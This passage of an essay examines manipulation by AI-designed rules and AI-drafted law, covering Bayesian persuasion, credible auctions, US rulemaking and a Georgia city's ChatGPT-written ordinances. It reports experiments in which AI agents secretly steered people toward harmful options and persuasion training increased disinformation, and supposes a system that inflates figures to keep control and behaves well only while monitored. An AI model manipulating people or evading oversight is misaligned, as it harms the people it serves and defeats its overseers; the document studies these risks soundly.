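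Others define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition fits the timer, because shoppers don't know it is fake. It doesn't fit nagging, or what web designers call a "roach motel", a service that is exhausting to cancel, because customers can see what the company is doing and many give up anyway.

Klenk proposes a different criterion, indifference. An influence is manipulative if its method was chosen to be effective and not to show people what reasons they have. Klenk's example is software that tries several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. If that version happens to be a roach motel, which is easy to sign up for and hard to leave, the site's owner has manipulated customers without intending to trick anyone. The criterion suits trained designers, which may have no intentions at all, but it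 is awkward for payment rules because it could treat identical rules differently. A rule that a network found by maximising contributions could count as manipulative, while the same rule would not if it came from an economist who wanted players to see that giving pays.

A more practical check is the publicity test, which a rule passes if it would still work when participants knew how and why it works. The philosopher Alan Strudler gives a similar partial definition of manipulation, in which a manipulator changes behaviour through events that work "only because the person is unaware" of them. A cigarette tax passes the test because smokers who know all about it still face the higher price, but the fake timer fails because it wouldn't hurry people who knew it was fake.

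Researchers can run the test as an experiment by explaining a rule and its purpose to one group but not to another. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did half of this in their common-pool experiments, where the one-line formula worked well on players who had read a description of it. They gave players no such description of the common-pool network, which briefly excluded people and then made generous offers to bring them back. This approach might work differently on players who expected it.

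The test can mislead in both directions. A travel authority that pays only reluctant cyclists may find that its payments stop working once everyone knows about them, because people start feigning reluctance, but this is gaming by participants, not manipulation of them. A roach motel is manipulative yet passes the test, as does some steering by selective information.

### Steering a rational judge with true information

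In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no further information she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but by law he must report the full result.

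If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. He does better with a less accurate one that gives one of two results:

- A guilty defendant always gets the result "guilty".
- An innocent defendant gets "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. All 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones get the result "guilty". The judge knows how the investigation works, so she calculates that a defendant with this result has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The other 40 are certainly innocent, so she acquits them. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

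The prosecutor cannot push the figure any higher. If more than 30 innocent people got the result "guilty", guilt would become less likely than innocence and the judge would stop convicting. (With exactly 30 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then convicts. If she needed slightly more than even odds, he would catch slightly fewer innocent people.)

The investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's results, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so she is still right in 70. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

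The prosecutor's scheme is manipulative by Klenk's criterion, because he chose his tests for the convictions they would bring. Yet it passes the publicity test, and he has not lied to the judge, hidden anything from her or exploited a bias. A designer of rules could do the same without changing any payments. Suppose people will pay into a project only if it is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, and 30 per cent of projects succeed. A platform that earns a fee on every funded project could design its quality check so that people fund 60 per cent of them, half of which then fail. Publishing how the check works would not help, but letting someone other than the platform design it would.

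### Promising one rule and running another

An auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately may be able to break the rules he announced without being caught. If Ada bids 10 and Ben bids 7 in a second-price auction, Ada should pay 7. The auctioneer can charge her 9.99 and say that this was the second-highest bid. Ada cannot tell that he is lying, because a rival might really have bid 9.99.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auctioneer's deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened had the auctioneer followed them. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation is worth more to the auctioneer than following the rules. They examine which revenue-maximising auctions are credible, assuming that only winners pay and that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

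In a second-price auction, the auctioneer can profit by cheating without the bidders noticing. This isn't possible in an auction where the winner pays her own bid. Suppose Ada bids more than Ben. She knows what she bid, so she will notice if the auctioneer charges her more, and selling to Ben instead would bring in less money.

The ascending auction is credible too. The price rises until only one bidder is left, and that bidder pays the price at which the last rival quit. Suppose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, Ada and Ben are the last two bidders, and Ben quits at 7. The auctioneer could invent a rival and push the price to 8, but she knows only that Ada's value lies between 7 and 12. Ada would quit before 8 one time in five, so the trick earns 8 × 4/5 = 6.4 on average, less than the 7 the auctioneer can get for certain.

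Without a minimum price, if Ben quit at 3, faking bids up to 6 would earn 6 × 6/9 = 4 on average instead of 3. The revenue-maximising auction already starts at 6, which removes this incentive.

The result is a trilemma. A revenue-maximising auction can have any two of these properties but not all three:

| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Truthful bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
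| Winner pays own bid | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Akbarpour and Li give real examples of this manipulation. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging an elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. A trade newsletter reported that online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in. Publishing the final price doesn't stop such manipulation, since every losing bidder can believe that someone else made the second-highest bid.

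The usual remedy is to let participants see more. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that even an auction in which the winner pays their own bid loses credibility when the best minimum price depends on a cost that only the auctioneer knows. Announcing the minimum publicly restores credibility, unless the auctioneer colludes with a bidder before the announcement. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes a cryptographic remedy, the deferred-revelation auction, in which bidders commit to their bids over a public channel and reveal them later. For some distributions of values, this auction is truthful, credible and revenue-maximising.

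AI designers raise the same problem whenever a payout depends on what other people did in private. GemNet calculates each bidder's menu of prices from her rivals' bids, so a bidder who sees only her own menu has to trust whoever runs the network. In the Democratic AI experiments, by contrast, the results screen showed every player's contribution and payout, so players could at least check that the payouts added up to 1.6 times the contributions.

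### Experiments on machines that steer people

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan gave an early demonstration of such manipulation in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They used neural network models of human choice to create artificial opponents that push a person's choices towards a target pattern. The opponents succeeded in all three tasks tested, which were simple and involved choosing between options, holding back a response and dealing with another player.

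An opponent could manipulate a person's choices without changing the size of any reward. Suppose a program must assign the same number of rewards to each of two buttons but can choose when they are available. It can schedule the first button's rewards for when the person is likely to press that button, and the second button's rewards for when she is likely to press the first and miss them. She learns to favour the first button, although the equal totals look fair.

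Language models can also steer people by talking to them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary dilemmas with an AI agent. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after the conversation. Some agents tried to help, while others secretly promoted a harmful option.

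In financial dilemmas, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with a secretly manipulative agent and 28.3 per cent with a helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent.) In emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. Giving the manipulative agent a list of psychological tactics made no noticeable difference. Most participants rated the manipulative agents as helpful, including 86.8 per cent of those who discussed finances with an agent without the list. But participants had nothing at stake, and people may follow advice more readily about an imaginary purchase than about a real one.

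Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The team, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements. Each study followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition.
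2. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side.
3. For half of the chat group, the model's instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they told it not to deceive or invent anything.
4. Participants gave their view again, then had a chance to act on it, partly with their own bonus money.

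The table shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side changed sides, and how many of all participants committed money. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Chat, hidden goal only | Chat, told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate v. cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investments: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Investments: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
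| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Public policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. In the first row, 327 people changed sides after the manipulative chat and 175 did not. After reading the cards, 153 people changed sides and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore (327/175)/(153/282), or 3.44.

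The model changed many participants' minds about investments and policy, but it had a smaller effect on their spending, and that effect was statistically significant only for investments. Participants put the money towards whichever view they ended up with, so the amount measures their commitment to that view more than their obedience to the model.

These figures compare a one-sided conversation with a one-sided set of cards. No group talked to a model that argued openly and fairly, so the studies cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of an engaging conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that chatting may have helped people understand the investments.

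In the policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its messages when it was instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. The two versions changed minds at almost the same rate. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to persuade people, while those in which it disparaged other groups were more likely to. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US.

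### What a designer that maximises votes or cooperation might learn

A network that only divides a fund can't make emotional appeals, but it can still learn people's weaknesses. The Democratic AI network was trained on clones that reproduce human habits, and Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for designing mechanisms. But training rewards rules that exploit a bias just as it rewards rules that allow for it.

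If voters judge a game mostly by its last few rounds, a rule that pays a player 2 coins in each of the first five rounds and 8 in each of the last five is more likely to win her vote than a rule that pays 5 every round, even though both pay 50 in total. The uneven rule would probably fail the publicity test, since a player who knew why the early payouts were low could correct her impression. The Democratic AI network could not have learned to do this, because it had no memory and could not track the rounds.

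The display can sway votes too. In those experiments, the screen first showed "original project earnings" in equal shares, then the earnings after the referee's changes. Under the strict egalitarian rule the two charts were identical, so the referee seemed to do nothing, which may have lost it some votes. The researchers chose this display and used it for every rule. A designer who controlled the screen could have tested different displays and kept whichever won the most votes.

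A designer that maximises cooperation also has an incentive to talk trusting players into giving at a loss. When the fund is shared equally, a player who gives one coin gets 0.4 back and the other three get 1.2 between them. Her gift therefore raises total income by 0.6 coins but costs her 0.6, and a score based only on total income would count this as a success. A rule that pays her back more than she gives can bring about the same cooperation without exploiting her trust.

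### Bad orders, bad measures and ends of the system's own

An AI designer could raise contributions to a common fund by showing players inflated figures for what others have given. The same manipulation can have different causes, which call for different remedies.

- **A bad objective.** The operator takes a percentage of the fund and wants contributions at any cost. The system works as ordered, so the remedy is to restrain the operator.
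- **A flawed proxy.** The operator wants players to be better off but trains the system on contributions, which are easier to measure. The remedy is a better measure, or a penalty for false figures.
- **Ends of the system's own.** The operator measures the right thing, but the system has acquired another goal, such as staying in charge of the fund, and inflates the figures to serve it. A better measure may not help, because the system could behave well only while someone is checking.

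Advertising auctioneers who raise their minimum prices after seeing the bids are an example of a bad objective, and they can do this without AI. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides evidence about flawed proxies. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and in sales, a 6.3 per cent gain came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The gains may differ in size with human audiences, but any audience that sometimes rewards falsehood would create the same training pressure.

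The conversation experiments cannot show whether a system would form manipulative goals of its own, because the researchers supplied the hidden goals. The cause of manipulation is also hard to identify from behaviour alone. A flawed proxy probably caused the false figures if they disappear for good once the score penalises them. That explanation is less likely if they return whenever monitoring stops, although the operator may simply have trained the system to avoid detection.

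### Safeguards and how they fail

Publishing the rules removes influence that depends on secrecy, such as the late payouts that win votes. It does not prevent manipulation like the prosecutor's investigation, which the judge understood completely, and it does little about pressure that people can already see. Someone also has to verify that the published rule is the one in use. Klenk warns that treating manipulation as a problem of secrecy can make victims responsible for learning to spot it.

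An auditor can check which inputs affect a policy's output by changing them one at a time. This is easy for the Democratic AI network, whose rule fits on a chart. But this test doesn't show why people respond to the output as they do, so audits also need to measure what happens to participants.

Messages are harder to audit than payouts. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to detect manipulative tactics, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples but only 57 per cent on difficult ones. Even a perfect count of tactics would be a poor guide to harm, because the extra tactics changed the results so little.

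Restricting what the designer can do is more reliable, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise manipulation. The Democratic AI network could only divide the fund, and could not create or destroy coins, send messages or alter the screen. But a restricted designer also can't do useful things, such as explain to a confused player why giving benefits them. Even tight restrictions leave some room for steering. The prosecutor, for example, could not lie or withhold a result but still doubled the number of convictions.

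A right to leave limits how much participants can lose if leaving is easy and they know when to do it. A designer scored on how many people stay has a reason to make leaving difficult, creating what is called a roach motel, so someone other than the designer should control the exit. People who don't realise that a system is working against them have no reason to leave, and most of the participants whom Sabour and colleagues' agents misled considered those agents helpful. Leaving an income tax system may mean emigrating, which few people can afford to do over a bad tax schedule.

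## Who answers for rules that an AI drafted

People who can't leave a system of rules can still challenge it, but only if someone is responsible for the rules and can explain them. The closest real cases are governments using language models to draft regulations and local laws. These models write text on request and have no objective to maximise, so they are not AI designers in the sense used so far.

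A rule can be harder to explain when a language model drafted it. If someone asks why the AI Economist chose a certain tax rate, its builders can reply that the rate scored well on equality times productivity in their simulation. This may not be a good reason to pay the tax, but people can at least learn which measure was used and who chose it. If someone asks why an ordinance drafted by a language model charges $25 a year, the only answer may be that the model wrote $25. In both cases, though, a person puts the machine's proposed rule into force.

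### What US law asks of a rule-maker

US federal agencies issue binding regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, describes the default procedure:

1. The agency publishes a proposal that explains what it intends to do.
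2. Anyone may send in comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. The agency must consider them and respond to the significant ones.
3. The agency issues a final rule with a detailed legal and policy justification, often hundreds of pages long.
4. People who object can sue, and a court then checks whether the rule is lawful and whether it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The court's test concerns the agency's reasoning as well as the result. A rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave an implausible explanation. The evidence is in the docket, a public file with the proposal, the supporting analyses and every comment. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) cites a government survey of 52 program offices, almost all of which reported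 that comments had led to some substantive change in final rules.

Agencies may use computer models, but they must explain the assumptions and methods behind them. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the same duty covers language models. An agency would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They add that a federal appeals court has held since well before language models existed that the agency, not the computer, is responsible for the policy decision.

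Ascher and Lewis also think the law requires officials to deliberate, and that an agency could therefore lose in court for merely approving a model's text, even if the text contained no errors. Ascher calls such arguments reasonable but untested.

### The Department of Transportation's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of rule-writing with Google's Gemini. According to ProPublica, which reported the plan the following month, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest. He took a topic from the audience, typed in keywords and got a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

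The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January 2026 that the department did not need perfect or even very good rules, only "good enough" ones. He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

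Some staff objected that mistakes in transport rules can kill people. Since President Trump returned to office, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes.

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on an earlier and even more ambitious plan, a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, that proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. As Ascher and Lewis describe it, the plan was meant to save 93 per cent of the labour and allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal. Someone reading 250 words a minute could read 3,000 words in that time. The plan also allowed 0.01 seconds of review per comment, so a million comments would take less than three hours.

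The flood of rescissions that DOGE had scheduled for autumn 2025 had not appeared when Ascher and Lewis wrote. They quote DOGE's former general counsel, who said that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. Other projects continued:

- Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes a planned tool called SweetREX that could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule. Each agency would decide how much human oversight to add.
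- The Treasury reported a tool that identifies regulations for rescission and drafts the documents.
- By August 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using generative AI to judge whether each commenter supported or opposed a proposal, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation's published plans listed a similar use.

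The best-documented federal uses therefore concern comments more than the text of rules. This work matters because an agency that misreads comments can lose in court. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulations*, compared an AI-drafted final rule with the Department of Transportation's real one and found that the model's recommendations gave too much weight to how many commenters took a position and too little to their evidence. Models have improved greatly since, so current systems may not share this fault, but it is worth testing for. It would be serious, because comments are not votes and their numbers are easy to fake. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general, which found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated.

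The U.S. Department of Transportation has meanwhile tightened its procedures on paper. Its *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which took effect in May, commits the department to publishing material information it relies on and adds a further round of notice for rules that cost the economy $100 million a year or more. Faster drafting cannot shorten that round. The document also repeats a presidential order that agencies identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation. This gives staff many more documents to write, and so a reason to automate the writing.

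### Kingsland, Georgia

The fullest record of AI-drafted law comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people. In autumn 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, sent his entire ChatGPT history of 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, all from a free account. Hsieh published the results in Transformer as *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

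Spell at first used ChatGPT mostly for tasks like editing emails. By spring 2025 he was using it almost every working day, and the city had begun to pass ordinances and policies that ChatGPT had largely written. Some covered employee benefits and his own powers as city manager. ChatGPT wrote a policy on pregnant workers in about 15 seconds. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), an anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody told the council that AI had written the texts before it voted on them.

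An ordinance on backflow (water running the wrong way through the pipes) shows how a request could grow. In October 2025 Spell asked for a draft, and the session went like this:

1. ChatGPT wrote a draft and offered to turn it into a full ordinance with definitions and a transition plan. Spell replied "yes" 40 seconds later.
2. ChatGPT wrote the ordinance and offered a resolution setting fees, inspection schedules and deadlines. Spell replied "yes".
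3. ChatGPT wrote the resolution and offered a guide for city staff and water customers. Spell replied "yes" again.

The session lasted about three minutes, and two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. The package included a $25 annual registration fee, which the water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees.

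Spell asked for a fee resolution only after ChatGPT suggested one. From April 2025, more than half of its replies to him ended by offering a specific next step. In the research systems described earlier, people first choose what the system can adjust, and then the search begins. In Kingsland, ChatGPT's suggestions helped determine what the city would regulate, although Spell did not accept every offer.

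The data center ordinance had larger consequences. In December 2025 Spell pasted in rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland, which took under a minute. The council passed the result 3–0 in March 2026. One member praised the work before the vote and said he or she did not know who had done it. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) lists the problems that emerged:

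- The ordinance confined large data centers to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone.
- It let the city manager waive a requirement on cooling systems.
- The city had held no public hearing. Transformer reported that Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that it may not have been necessary here.

Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that would allow data centers. When a local environmental group brought up the missing hearing, Spell asked ChatGPT to reword an email to the group "without sound like we broke the law". The businessman withdrew his request in May, after the commander of a nearby naval base objected, and the council later rescinded the ordinance.

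Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance, that AI is not running the city, and that the city uses a draft unchanged if it meets the city's needs. The logs can't disprove this, because they record how long Spell spent with ChatGPT, not how long anyone spent reading a draft before a vote. But a reader who knew the city should have caught the missing zoning district and the wrongly recurring fee, and both errors survived. Cities can also copy laws badly or omit hearings without AI. ChatGPT reduced the effort needed to produce a finished-looking text, in a city where the manager also does work that a lawyer or grant writer would do elsewhere.

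We can't tell from the Kingsland case how common this is, because the other governments did not hand over comparable records. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports another case in Fulton County, Georgia, where two commissioners argued in September 2026 after one said that AI tools had written some agenda items in full or in part.

Brazil had a similar case three years earlier. In October 2023, all 36 members of the Porto Alegre city council voted for a bill on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The bill's sponsor, councilman Ramiro Rosario, revealed this six days after the law took effect, according to SCMP. Rosario chose to disclose it, while the disclosure in Kingsland came from a reporter's request. No procedure in either city revealed the AI's role before the vote.

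### Authorship that nobody can detect

This problem is harder for a person who wants to challenge a federal rule. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, explains why in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To argue in court that an agency used AI improperly, a challenger has to know which rule the AI drafted. Agencies do not disclose this for individual rules, and nobody can reliably tell from the text.

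Courts widen the gap by applying the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their jobs properly unless there is good evidence otherwise. A challenger therefore needs evidence of improper drafting, but most of it is in the agency's own files. Dooling accepts that the public has never known who wrote each part of a regulation, but she argues that this was tolerable only while people could assume that the agency itself controlled the writing.

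A court can strike down a rule that contradicts its evidence or ignores a serious objection, whether a person or a model wrote it. But when no one can detect that a model wrote a rule, it is harder to challenge one whose published reasons look sound but were never weighed by an official. Someone who thinks good stated reasons are enough to make a rule lawful has little cause to worry about this, but Dooling does, because she holds that people should make policy decisions.

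Disclosure would narrow the gap. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes a comment his group submitted on a proposed rule about federal employment. The comment asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product it used, how it chose and bought that product, what prompts staff entered, what output they got, how they checked and used it, and whether outsiders were involved. Ascher doubts that the law already requires agencies to disclose every use of AI, but thinks they probably have to give a reasoned response to a comment that argues for disclosure.

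The other route is to demand the documents, as the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward has done by suing four federal bodies for records about their use of AI in removing regulations. Sometimes the evidence comes out by accident. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, reports that a member of Congress used Claude to help write part of a defence bill, and that this became known because the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record along with the text.

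### When officials do the reasoning

Skerry (2026), writing for Public Citizen, argues that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. Ascher takes a middle position in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). He compares a language model to a diligent junior employee who can survey the literature, argue against a proposal, improve the prose and sort comments, as long as a manager properly reviews the work.

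His main limit is that an agency should not use a model for a task if checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the task. A lawyer can check a model's conclusion that a rule fits one court decision by reading the decision, but to check that the rule fits all relevant decisions, the lawyer would have to redo the research.

Comment summaries are hard to check. Suppose a model summarises 50,000 comments and leaves out the only one that points out a dangerous engineering flaw. Staff who read 500 comments chosen at random would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing that comment. Ascher suggests better checks, such as comparing the model's summary with comments that staff have independently judged significant, or testing the model on past rulemakings where the agency's own analysis already exists. But he doubts whether agencies can check such work well enough, and they could lose the rule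 if they fail.

He also wants reviewers to see the prompts. Models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, so "explain why this rule should go" and "should this rule go?" can produce very different analyses. A supervisor who reads only the output can't tell which question the model was asked. Ascher and Lewis point out that officials legally must not have a completely closed mind about a rule while they are still receiving comments. Apparently no court has ever disqualified anyone on this ground, since even stubborn people can change their minds, but a prompt could make a model incapable of conceding anything.

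Dooling objects that people often work out what they think by writing. Ascher quotes her as saying that "[i]f you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." On this view, an official who edits a fluent draft has done different work from one who had to build the argument, even if the final texts are identical. The objection seems most convincing for a rule's central choices, such as how much cost to accept for more safety, and least convincing for formatting or a list of definitions.

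### Caputo and Broughel on scrutiny

Some scholars hope that AI will make agencies easier to hold to account. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap". Governing complicated technology requires expert agencies, but their expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. The law responded by demanding records and reasons from agencies, and the accumulated demands have made government both less effective and harder to understand. Caputo thinks that AI could help make government "scrutable", so that outsiders can see how it works.

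Broughel replies that this assumes an agency's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used. In his view, most decisions are shaped outside the public process, which is largely a formality. An agency with better tools and the same incentives would then produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions. He says Caputo describes what agencies could produce but leaves out what they are trying to achieve.

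Broughel also expects AI to make public comments less useful to agencies. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it showed that the sender had a stake in the rule and probably knew something about it. Once anyone can generate one, agencies may discount them all, and knowledgeable people have less reason to write. An essay in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, makes a similar point about agencies' written responses. The law treats these responses as evidence that officials have thought about the comments, but they are weaker evidence when a model can write them in seconds.

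In a note published with the essay, Caputo sums up Broughel's worry as "scrutability theater", in which agencies adopt AI but carry on much as before. He accepts that more capable agencies might not be more accountable and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he argues that Congress, courts and the public can also have powerful AI and could use it to oversee agencies directly, which would change how agencies are motivated to act.

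This answer works for only some failings. A citizens' group with a good model could check every citation in a 300-page justification and list the comments that the agency ignored, but it couldn't find a motive that the agency never wrote down. Kingsland's ordinance looked good enough for a council member to praise it, and Hsieh could show how the city had made it only because he had the chat logs. If Spell had discussed the ordinance with a lawyer or a lobbyist instead, there would probably be no transcript. AI drafting could make rule-making easier to scrutinise than it has ever been, if the law required officials to keep and publish the logs.

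### Why human sign-off can be nominal

Every plan described here keeps a person in the process, but an approval signature doesn't show whether that person checked the draft. One reason reviews become nominal is that AI can draft rules much faster than people can check them. If a draft takes 20 minutes to generate and a careful review takes two working days, or 16 hours, one person producing drafts all day would keep 48 reviewers busy. Without those reviewers, either the drafts wait or the reviews get shorter, and a department that is "flooding the zone", in Zerzan's phrase, will not want the drafts to wait.

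Ascher concludes that the number of people available to review should limit how much an agency generates. An official at the Department of Transportation described the same limit as a fault. He told a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that staff would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

Even a reviewer with enough time may not review a draft properly. People tend to trust confident, well-written machine output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to object. Kingsland's water superintendent saw at once that the annual fee was wrong, but Spell, who approved the text, apparently did not. A reviewer who sees only one draft is also likely to correct its wording without asking whether a different rule would be better.

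Dooling calls the "human in the loop" an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public on significant rules, and would rather bring algorithms into a process that people run. The AI Governance Institute suggests requiring at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI-drafted text, but a trivial edit, such as correcting a comma, would meet that requirement. A stronger test would be to plant errors in some drafts, such as a zoning district that doesn't exist, and count how many the reviewers find before the text moves to the next stage.

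### Dividing the responsibility

Several parties contributed to Kingsland's $25 fee. OpenAI had built a chatbot that suggested further work, ChatGPT proposed a fee resolution and filled in the amounts, Spell accepted it, and the city adopted it. In another case, Hsieh asked what certain terms in a resolution meant, and Spell answered that one would have to ask GPT where they came from. A model can't take responsibility for the terms it drafts, which leaves open what OpenAI, Spell and the city can each reasonably answer for.

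| Who | What they can answer for | What they would need to have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Official who used the model | The instructions, and whether the draft suited the place and the law | Prompts, outputs, edits, and the sources and experts consulted |
| Agency or council | The decision, its reasons, and enough staff to check drafts | Which texts AI drafted, who approved them, how the agency tested the tool |
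| Vendor that adapted the model | The way it set up the product | Hidden instructions, added training data, tests, conflicts of interest |
| Model developer | The model's general behaviour | The version in use that day, known weaknesses, changes to default behaviour |

The legal duties fall almost entirely on the agency. This keeps an agency from escaping a lawsuit by blaming its software, but it puts little pressure on the companies whose choices shape the drafts. Contractors already pose this problem. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter examine private firms that agencies hire to help write rules, and find conflicts of interest that current law does not adequately address. They also warn that an agency that relies on these firms may lose the ability to write rules itself, although some agencies hire them because they lack the staff to do so.

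An AI vendor's influence on a rule is harder to see than a consultant's. A consultant who wants a favourable clause has to write it into the draft, whereas a vendor could tilt every draft slightly by changing one line of a model's hidden instructions, and no single draft would reveal the change. An agency could guard against this with a contract that requires the vendor to disclose the instructions and give notice of every change. Spell had no such contract because he was using a free account.

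The developer also bears some responsibility, though its responsibility is the most remote. OpenAI did not choose Kingsland's fee, and it had no way of knowing that a request for a backflow ordinance would become law. But it built a product that often ended its replies by proposing the next document, and it could measure how those proposals affected public officials, which the officials themselves could not do.

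All of these records have to exist from the start, because nobody can recreate a lost session by asking the model again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer the next day, and developers regularly replace their models.

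## Whether people have reason to accept rules made by an AI

A resident of Kingsland could read every chat log behind an ordinance and still ask why she should obey it. Her question is about legitimacy. In the moral sense, an authority is legitimate if it has the right to make rules that bind other people, while many social scientists call it legitimate if people accept its rules as binding. The two don't always go together, since a government that jails its critics may be widely accepted, and people may evade a tax that a freely elected parliament passed. The votes in the Democratic AI experiments measured a kind of acceptance, so they can't show that anyone would have the right to impose the network's rule outside a game.

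Philosophers also disagree about where the moral right to make rules comes from. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes instrumentalists, who judge a procedure only by its results, and proceduralists, who judge it by qualities such as whether the people affected can understand and contribute to it. He thinks both views lead to odd conclusions. An instrumentalist might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a proceduralist might have to approve of a respectful process that clearly leads to bad decisions. Danaher therefore counts both results and procedure, so a gain in one can sometimes make up for a loss in the other.

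### The argument from better results

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, makes a limited case for letting AI decide policy. It comes to this:

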